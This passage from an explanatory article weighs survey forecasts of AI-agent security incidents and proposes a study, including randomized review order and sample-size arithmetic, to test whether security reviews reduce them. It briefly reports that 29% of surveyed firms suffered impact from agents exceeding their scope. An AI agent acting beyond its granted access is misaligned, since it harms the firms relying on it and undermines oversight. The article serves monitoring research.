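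Although 97% of leaders expect a material incident, the share of firms that have one could be lower. If every leader thought an incident was 60% likely, all of them could reasonably say they expected one, and they would be right about the odds if 60% of firms had one. That share also depends on what counts as "material". In EMA's survey, 29% of firms had already suffered measurable impact from an agent that exceeded its scope, but EMA surveyed different firms and asked about a different period.

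Incidents will also be hard to attribute to agents, since only 26% of Arkose's respondents were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused one. To test the forecast fairly, Arkose would have to survey the same 300 leaders again, define a material incident in advance, and report "don't know" as a separate answer.

### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could test the effect of review directly by following a random sample of firms over time. The Israeli survey shows that the sampling is possible, since 81% of firms replied when the law required it. For each firm, the researchers would need:

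- an inventory of agents, compiled with the same scanning tools everywhere and checked against what staff say they use, with a record of what each agent can read, change or spend;
- the date and content of every security review, including whether it led to any limit on the agent;
- the same logging on reviewed and unreviewed agents, so that firms with better monitoring do not appear to have more incidents;
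- a record of each incident over at least the next 12 months, classified by people who do not know whether anyone had reviewed the agent.

The analysis would compare agents with similar access and count incidents per agent per month so that companies with many agents do not automatically look worse. Attacks through a shared supplier, as with LiteLLM, would need separate treatment because one attack can affect thousands of agents at once.

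This design would still leave doubt about cause, because careful teams may both seek reviews and build safer agents. Researchers could remove most of that doubt by randomizing the order of reviews. For example, a security team with 200 unreviewed agents of similar risk, too many to check in a week, could review a randomly chosen half now and the rest six months later, comparing the two groups in the meantime. This would not reduce the number of agents reviewed, but the most dangerous ones should be reviewed first and left out of the experiment.

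The number of agents needed depends on how rare incidents are. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% confidence level, each group needs approximately:

7.84 × (r1 + r2) ÷ (r1 − r2)² agent-months

With monthly incident rates of 1% and 3%, each group needs 784 agent-months, or about 131 agents followed for six months. If only serious incidents count, at rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, each group needs 7,840 agent-months, or about 1,307 agents over the same period. Agents in the same company share logins, suppliers and staff, so their incidents are not independent, and the required sample could be several times larger. A single company could therefore measure the effect of review on minor incidents, but a study of serious ones would need many companies.

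Insurers could run a cheaper version without random ordering. They already ask applicants about their controls, and could also ask for an agent inventory and the date of each review. If 0.1% of well-governed policyholders and 0.3% of the others filed an agent-related claim in a year, the same formula would require 7,840 policyholders in each group, and Coalition has more than 100,000 in total. Its claims staff would first have to record whether an agent was involved in each loss and what that agent could access at the time.
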